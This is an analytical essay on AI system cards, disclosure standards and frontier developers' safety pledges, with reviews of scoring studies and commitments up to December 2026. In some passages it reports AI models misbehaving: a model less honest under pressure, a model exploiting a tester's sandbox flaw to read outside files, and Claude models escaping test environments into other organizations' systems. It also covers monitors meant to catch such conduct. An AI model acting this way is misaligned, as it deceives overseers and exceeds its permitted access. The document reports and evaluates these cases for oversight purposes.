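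Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages with nine sections, including the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, its results and its ethical problems. The main innovation was to break the results down by group. A smile detector that is right on 95 percent of 1,000 photographs could be right on 97 percent of 900 lighter-skinned faces and only 77 percent of 100 darker-skinned ones, and the overall figure would not show the difference. The card would also give results for combinations of groups, because a model can do well on women overall and on older people overall but fail on older women.

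Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would publish cards voluntarily because well-informed users could then pick the right model. They accepted that companies might keep some information private, such as details of their training data.

Two pages can describe a smile detector because it does only one thing. A general-purpose chatbot can write software, give medical advice or help plan a crime, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. Developers responded with longer system cards, such as OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4. By June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

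### Inside a system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is just over 200 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users.

| Part of the card | Pages | Examples of what it covers |
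|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research |
| Cyber | 14 | Ability to exploit software flaws, strength of the filters |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, hidden instructions planted in their material |
| Alignment | 49 | Honesty, sabotage, ability to evade monitoring |
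| Model welfare | 27 | The model's stated preferences and signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, professional work |

Seven pages cover bias and integrity, the category closest to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and some of those pages are about elections and political even-handedness.

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

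The card includes a lot of evidence about these judgments. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Specialists also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

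No one can tell from these numbers whether the model has crossed the higher threshold. On one test of designing genetic sequences, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the American labor market. It still placed the model below the threshold because reviewers found that its plans were overoptimistic, that it rarely produced new ideas, and that it made errors only an expert would catch. That judgment may well be right, but Anthropic gives no rule for combining good scores with bad reviews, so a reader who weighs them differently cannot show that the company broke its own standard.

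In another exercise, biologists and specialists in using AI models worked together to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic describes no comparison team that worked without it, such as the search-engine group in the first section's hypothetical biology test.

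The card then describes the safeguards against cyberattacks. A detector monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious conversations, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, Fable passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore reports cyber capability results only for Mythos with its safeguards off, and argues that Fable is no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. That argument depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic calls breaking them "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

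Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside organizations designed or ran several. The card has no separate chapter on the decision to release the model, so readers have to piece the reasoning together from the risk chapters. For each risk, Anthropic argues either that the model is below a threshold or that safeguards keep the risk low.

Anthropic's model card for Mythos 5.1 discloses much that a purely promotional document would have left out. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it exploited a flaw in an external tester's isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It makes these admissions partly because it now has to satisfy California's SB 53 and follows the EU's code of practice, not only out of goodwill. But SB 53 requires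 only summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, so much of the 200-page card still seems to be voluntary.

### What would it take to check one claim?

Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5.1 has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make models dangerous faster than safeguards can improve. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind and for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers.

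There is little public evidence of how fast AI capabilities are improving. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and its June predecessor 159.5. The company says recent models have stayed on roughly the same trend since an earlier jump. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the new score, 158.2 to 169.0, is too wide to show much about the pace of change over three months.

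Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could find the causes of real faults in the company's systems. The model scored below 85 percent, the minimum Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score. The test doesn't show how much faster researchers work with the model's help. The most direct evidence of that is a set of internal measures, many of which Anthropic redacted from its public risk report. Anthropic also concedes that these measures lag, so they could miss a very recent acceleration.

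The card includes an outside opinion from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It tentatively concluded that the model's abilities were not enough for "full automation or drastic acceleration" of AI research. In its summary, Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment, but METR stated in a footnote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

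A proper check would need a definition of "pace", a baseline period and the internal measures over time. It would also have to separate the effect of AI assistance from the effects of more staff and computing power. METR soon came closer to this than any outsider had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

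These findings do not clearly refute the card. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8, which is under the limit. But METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, so the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven pace of 1.08 to 2.52.

Anthropic had more doubts than it made public. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was true of that figure, but readers were unlikely to guess how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the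 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public still cannot check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers then have to trust an outside evaluator instead of the developer, and the evaluator needs the right, which METR had, to disclose when a redaction affects its findings.

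The argument continued after Anthropic released the next version of the model on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card in detail in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and titled the review's section on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### How complete and comparable are the cards?

Few models have close to 200 pages of documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, where cards range from detailed reports to a few short paragraphs. More than 90 percent of the 100 cards covered architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60 percent mentioned uses to avoid.

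The cards were also hard to compare, because readers could not look under the same heading in each one for safety tests. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, 52 for evaluation and eight for licenses.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues graded the public documentation of 50 models. For each item on their list, a program searched the web, and three language models read the results and voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Safety evaluation made up 25 percent of the score, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, made up another 20 percent. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent.

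The largest losses came from three safety topics, each worth up to four points per model, or 200 points across all 50.

| Topic | Points lost, out of 200 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behavior by the model | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety tests | 116 | 58% |

The exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator or journalist could repeat it every week. Its accuracy is less certain, because Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking the language models' verdicts against human readers' verdicts. If the search missed a document, the developer also lost points for information it had published. The description of the method is careless too, with 23 items in the text and 36 in the table. The score measures only how much a developer disclosed. xAI's documentation scored about 80 percent, but the Future of Life Institute later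 gave the company an F for safety.

A larger 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards. Developers were most likely to fill in the training section and least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models rose moderately. This is some evidence that detailed documentation attracts users, but it doesn't show that being candid about a model's dangers does.

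Detailed cards from frontier developers can be just as hard to compare, because each company defines its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. These ratings don't show that Astra is more capable at hacking, because the same model could be in the top category at one company and not at the other. OpenAI's level refers to finding unknown flaws and developing new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to run whole operations autonomously, invent new attacks and adapt to keep its access.

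Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added updated alignment tests to the Astra card on September 22 and an appendix about a new product a week later. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it in June, including figures that named the wrong product. Both companies listed their changes with dates. Mamirov and colleagues found that this is unusual, and that developers rarely update a model's documentation to reflect major changes to the model.

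### When a card is late or missing

Three of the leading developers released important models without a card in 2025.

| Model | Release | What happened to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | A short card appeared about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | OpenAI decided not to publish one |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | A card appeared the following month |

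Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use it. When the model card came out, outside experts complained that it had too little detail to show how well Google had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety promises.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. This reasoning has some merit, since a company that writes a full report for every minor model will have less time for the dangerous ones. But OpenAI was applying its own definition of a frontier model, and no outsider could overrule it. In May, the company published a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

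Safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 with no safety report.

In each case the company received bad publicity and kept selling the model. Criticism may have led Google and xAI to publish their cards sooner, but both companies might have published them anyway. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes nothing now risks a fine, and it can no longer exempt a model above the law's computing threshold by saying it is not a frontier model.

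### The problem with waiting until release

Even when a company publishes a system card on time, it has usually been using the model already. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively in their daily work before release. During that period, thieves could have stolen the model, or it could have damaged the company's systems, and the public had no system card for it.

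Some models never get a card. In a figure caption in its September card, Anthropic mentions two models, Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Such models could matter more than the public ones if a company keeps its most capable system for its own research. A rule that requires a document only on release might encourage companies to do so.

Because the model card is due at release, safety staff also have to finish it during a product launch, when every week of delay loses sales. They may run the quickest tests instead of the most informative ones. If a test gives an ambiguous result, repeating it could delay the launch for the whole company.

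The proposed remedy is for developers to report at fixed intervals, such as every three months. Each report would cover all the developer's models above a certain level of capability, including those used only inside the company. Staff could work to a predictable schedule, and the company could wait a month or two before publishing sensitive details to avoid revealing its next product to competitors.

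With regular reports, however, a developer could train a dangerous model the day after one report and not have to mention it until the next. Such reports therefore work best when safeguards have a margin of safety. If a company's protections are good enough for any model it is likely to train in the next six months, tests on the current model are useful evidence about its successor. Faster progress uses up that margin sooner. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company can now make as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, and the reports would need to be more frequent.

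Anthropic already combines the two approaches. It publishes a system card with each new model and, from time to time, a report on the risks from all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of July 15. The public learned of Model 1 and Model 2 from its section on unreleased models. The later card for Mythos 5.1 mostly explains what had changed since the report. This avoids repetition, but a careful reader has to read two long documents.

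SB 53 requires quarterly summaries on internal use, but they are confidential, so they do not help the researchers, journalists and customers who read model cards.

### Could a standard form do better?

The best-established common format comes from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies. In October 2023, the G7 issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, opened a voluntary reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same seven-part questionnaire, which covers matters such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, whereas those in the EU's Model Documentation Form go to regulators and business customers. Twenty organizations,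 including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round.

A common questionnaire avoids the problem of 97 names for the same section. But the Hiroshima questions cover an organization's general practices, and the OECD does not grade the free-text answers. A company can explain at length how it tests for biological risks without giving the results for any model, so the framework complements a system card but cannot replace it.

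Brooks, Huang and Mace raise a different complaint in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a brief for the Aspen Institute, a Washington think tank. They say officials cannot understand existing cards, and propose a short, plain-language version with six parts: the model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance, its known limitations and risks, its likely effects on society, and how it compares with foreign competitors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the template. Companies would use it voluntarily and receive public recognition, although federal agencies could require it in their contracts.

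Brooks and colleagues give an example of why omissions matter. A widely downloaded image model was trained on a public dataset that contained child sexual abuse material. The model's card included a warning about "disturbing content" but did not mention the abuse material or the study that found it. It also described a filter for unsafe images without disclosing that the filter caught only four of 12 harmful items in a small check.

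Their sample translation also shows the danger of simplifying. Their plain version of part of Meta's Llama 3.1 card says that training involved no "manual monitoring by humans", a claim that is not in the passage they quote from Meta. An official who read only the plain version might repeat the claim as Meta's own. Two of the six parts would also be hard for any company to fill in neutrally, since few developers would willingly say that their product destroys jobs or that a Chinese rival's is better.

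Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes an even shorter label. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in limiting what they must disclose. The label would give the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, the location of the developer's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on well-established benchmarks. Unlike the other two forms, the law would require it, but only from developers of base models, and any further disclosure would stay voluntary.

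| | Hiroshima framework | Policy model card | AI Model Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organization | One model | One base model |
| Main reader | Governments and other companies | Policymakers | Ordinary users |
| Legal status | Voluntary, in use | Proposed; voluntary unless an agency requires it | Proposed as a legal duty |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | General description of testing | Possibly, under known risks | Not listed |

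Perault first argues that startups are less able to bear the cost of accurate disclosure. A large company can spread the work across its legal and policy teams, while a startup may have no lawyer, and each error could bring a penalty. This is a serious objection to giving every developer the same duties. It is weaker against SB 53, because that law's requirements for smaller frontier developers already look much like Perault's label.

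His second argument is constitutional. American courts are more likely to uphold mandatory commercial disclosures if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to provide. Perault cites two cases in which federal appeals judges blocked California laws requiring internet companies to assess risks to children or report on how they moderate content. He expects the courts to treat mandatory predictions about AI risk the same way.

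A system card contains both opinions and facts. Whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of opinion, and a company might reasonably object to writing an essay on it for the government. The success rates of 40 and 15 percent in the hypothetical biology test are facts. Perault would require developers to publish standard benchmark scores, so his constitutional argument alone doesn't justify leaving results like these off the label.

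## What have developers promised governments, and have they kept their word?

In 2023, the largest developers promised the Biden White House that they would publish much of the information that system cards contain. This was one of eight commitments they made. Developers have since joined three other pledges, with varying formality.

| Pledge | Date | Companies | Main content | How an outsider could check it |
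|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | By reading what companies publish |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks are too high | By looking for the framework |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 29, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight | By watching two deadlines |
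| Dumfries House Principles | December 4, 2026 | At least 6 took part | Ten general principles | No agreed method |

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House created no system for monitoring what the companies did next. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises.

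| Promise | Indicators | What a company had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking its own models to find flaws) | 3 | Internal and external testers, and tests for every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 4 | Exchanges about risks with other companies and with government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | Cybersecurity, a program against insider threats, limited staff access |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 | Rewards for people who find flaws in its AI systems |
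| Watermarking | 4 | Marks or records that identify AI-made audio and images |
| Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, safety tests |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Empowered safety staff, work on privacy and child protection |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | Research on problems such as cancer, and training for workers |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model.

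The wording limited what the companies promised. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so on a literal reading, a company that never improved on its 2023 model had promised very little. The signatories also intended to keep the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act has released it from parts of the pledge, though these laws largely leave some of the promises to other laws, as SB 53 does with watermarking.

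### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Each indicator uses a phrase from the commitments. A company scored 1 if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues collected evidence up to December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About 53 percent of pairs received a point in the final scoring. Two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree on about half the pairs, so the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement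 to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
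| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The mean was 53 percent and the median 50 percent. Adobe's score of 37 percent is probably a misprint, because the published averages are consistent only with a score of 50 percent.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators. The five it missed included reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses, two of the basic contents of a model card. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

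Watermarking had the highest average score of any promise, at 92 percent, but that figure is misleading because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and passed all four indicators by default. Those four points added 13 percentage points to each company's total, as much as Apple's entire score. Apple does make such models and scored zero on watermarking. A company without them that scored 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent, would have 7 out of 26, or 27 percent, if the watermarking indicators were left out. The eight companies that do make image or audio models still averaged 84 percent on watermarking, and six of them help run an industry body that sets standards for recording where content came from.

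Security of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues report it as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, but the company scores they list fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17 percent. Even if all five had met two indicators, the average would have been only 21 percent.

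As in the independent rankings, a zero for security may reflect secrecy rather than carelessness. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company gave public evidence on each security indicator. Some of the zeros are also unfair because the White House gave the same list to companies that build frontier models and to companies that mostly build products on other companies' models. It makes little sense to mark down the second group for saying nothing about weights they do not have.

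### What does 53 percent mean?

The score is low partly because it measures public proof that companies kept their promises, so it does not mean that they broke 47 percent of them. The only information they had promised to publish was what falls under public reporting, so a company could have kept most of its other promises in private and still scored zero on them.

The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it did something that fitted a promise, even if it also did something that undermined that promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The wording in the commitments is only "protecting children", so almost any company could find something that qualifies.

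The pattern across companies is probably more reliable than the individual scores. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Extra time to publish probably doesn't explain this gap, since both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already doing roughly what the commitments described, in which case signing may have changed little.

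MIT Technology Review had done a similar exercise earlier. On the first anniversary of the commitments, it asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of it on sharing information or reporting publicly. The two exercises mostly agree, even though the magazine relied on what companies told it and the other exercise used what they had published.

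Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend that governments write different promises for different kinds of company, and that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they have done about each promise.

### Seoul: a document and a deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each also promised to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

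Anyone can check the last of these promises in a few minutes by looking for a framework on each company's website. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one when SaferAI's researchers scored the documents. Two of the others, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. Between 12 and 18 signatories had therefore published frameworks by that summer, and researchers have closely examined 12 of them. Some frameworks were late. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and finished it in August 2025.

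At least three-fifths of the signatories produced the promised framework, which compares well with the record on the 2023 commitments. But the pledge let each company choose its own thresholds, and SaferAI gave the frameworks a median score of 18 percent.

Companies have also found it easier to publish a framework than to follow one. xAI released Grok 4 without the test results that its framework had promised. The 60 British lawmakers who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Nobody has caught a signatory releasing a model above its own risk threshold, but this is weak evidence of good behavior because the company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

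### The promise to stop

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most important one and the hardest to keep. Several companies had already made a version of it in their own policies, and the four best known of them have since loosened theirs.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. The February 2026 version contains no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

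OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, and ruled out releasing one whose remaining risk was above "medium". In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, reasoning that such a release would change the overall danger. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and still released it. The 2023 wording would have allowed this only if OpenAI judged that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "medium" or lower.

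Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start. In its May 2024 framework, the company planned to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. It later described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It argued that one company's precautions do little for society if a competitor's equally capable model has none.

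In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index named Meta as one of four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A reviewer less worried about catastrophic risk might have called some of the changes realistic.

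The companies' argument has some force. If one of five equally advanced developers pauses for six months, the other four still reach the dangerous level on schedule. The one that paused loses customers, and possibly the influence it might have used to make the others more careful. But this was equally true in 2023, when the companies made the promises. They now have more to lose by keeping them, whereas a company whose models are years away from a threshold gives up nothing by promising to stop there.

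Making the promise conditional on rivals also means it commits developers to little. If four developers would each stop only if the others did, all four can carry on without breaking their word. Someone would have to get them to stop together, as the companies themselves increasingly say. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by September 2026, several of the chief executives who had dropped or qualified their own pledges were calling for the industry to slow down, most insistently Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

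It is also debatable whether any of the four broke a promise. Each changed its policy before admitting that it had reached a point where the old wording would have required it to stop. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on the pledge, since a pledge the company can withdraw protects them only until the company finds it too burdensome to keep. SB 53 has made quiet withdrawals harder, because a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why.

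### Six signatures at the White House

The third pledge followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page text, which Trump posted on his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new term for AI, while Duball uses its other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this pledge.

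As Mascellino describes the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
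- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In 2023 the companies promised to tell the public about their models, and in Seoul they promised to publish a framework. In the 2026 Joint Commitment, they promised instead to organize themselves better internally. Suppose a model more than doubled novices' success rate, as in the hypothetical biology test from the first section. Under the Joint Commitment, the developer's controls should detect the problem, the internal team and the auditor should notice if the controls fail, and directors should hear about it.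 But the company still decides whether the increase is acceptable, and none of the four layers requires it to tell anyone outside.

There is still a good case for oversight from inside the companies. Wang and colleagues gave 11 companies zero for securing their model weights because they could read only what those companies had published. An auditor with access to the building could find out whether the security exists. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. If those staff had been reporting to an independent board committee, their warning might have reached someone with the authority to act on it.

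Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", but announced no way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, which, if true, would make the external auditors' work difficult too.

### Dates for the promises

At first the Joint Commitment had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it agreed on dates with the six companies, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies listed there include SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

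| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

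The dates make the pledge easier to test than the 2023 commitments, for which the White House never requested a progress report. By January 1 anyone will be able to see whether all six companies have announced a roadmap. The other items are harder to check from outside, since a company can form a team or hire an auditor without publishing anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, so one that never holds it could claim to have tried.

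It is also odd that companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, because the auditors may at first have little to audit against. They could help write the standards meanwhile, but they would then be judging their own work.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but says that any repercussions for missing one are unknown, while Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. The companies do have a political reason to comply. A Congress with a Democratic majority takes office in January, between the two deadlines, and six missed promises would help members who want a law argue for one.

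### Is the Joint Commitment enough?

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in the Brookings Institution commentary *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The four layers support his objection. A company that sets itself undemanding controls can pass an honest audit, because the company decides what the controls are meant to do and the auditor assesses whether they do it. The mandatory audits in Illinois will have much the same weakness, but there the company at least has to publish a redacted copy of the report.

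Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. In comments that Duball quotes, he argues that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions and that the American public bears the consequences. An auditor does not change that incentive, and a company may treat an audit as a formality unless it expects to pay for the damage it causes.

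The libertarian Cato Institute is more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the document as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and calls it in many ways a positive step, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The commitment also has the advantage of speed, since the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The companies can also change the standards at their next meeting without a new statute, though this means they can weaken them too.

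Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start" and that the signatories did not regard it as the only thing they would ever do. The Biden White House also presented the 2023 commitments as a start, calling them a critical step. Three years later, the promises are narrower and have ten fewer signatories.

### The King's principles

The newest pledge is a set of ten shared principles that barely counts as a pledge. In September 2026 King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the principles. It published them on December 4, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors.

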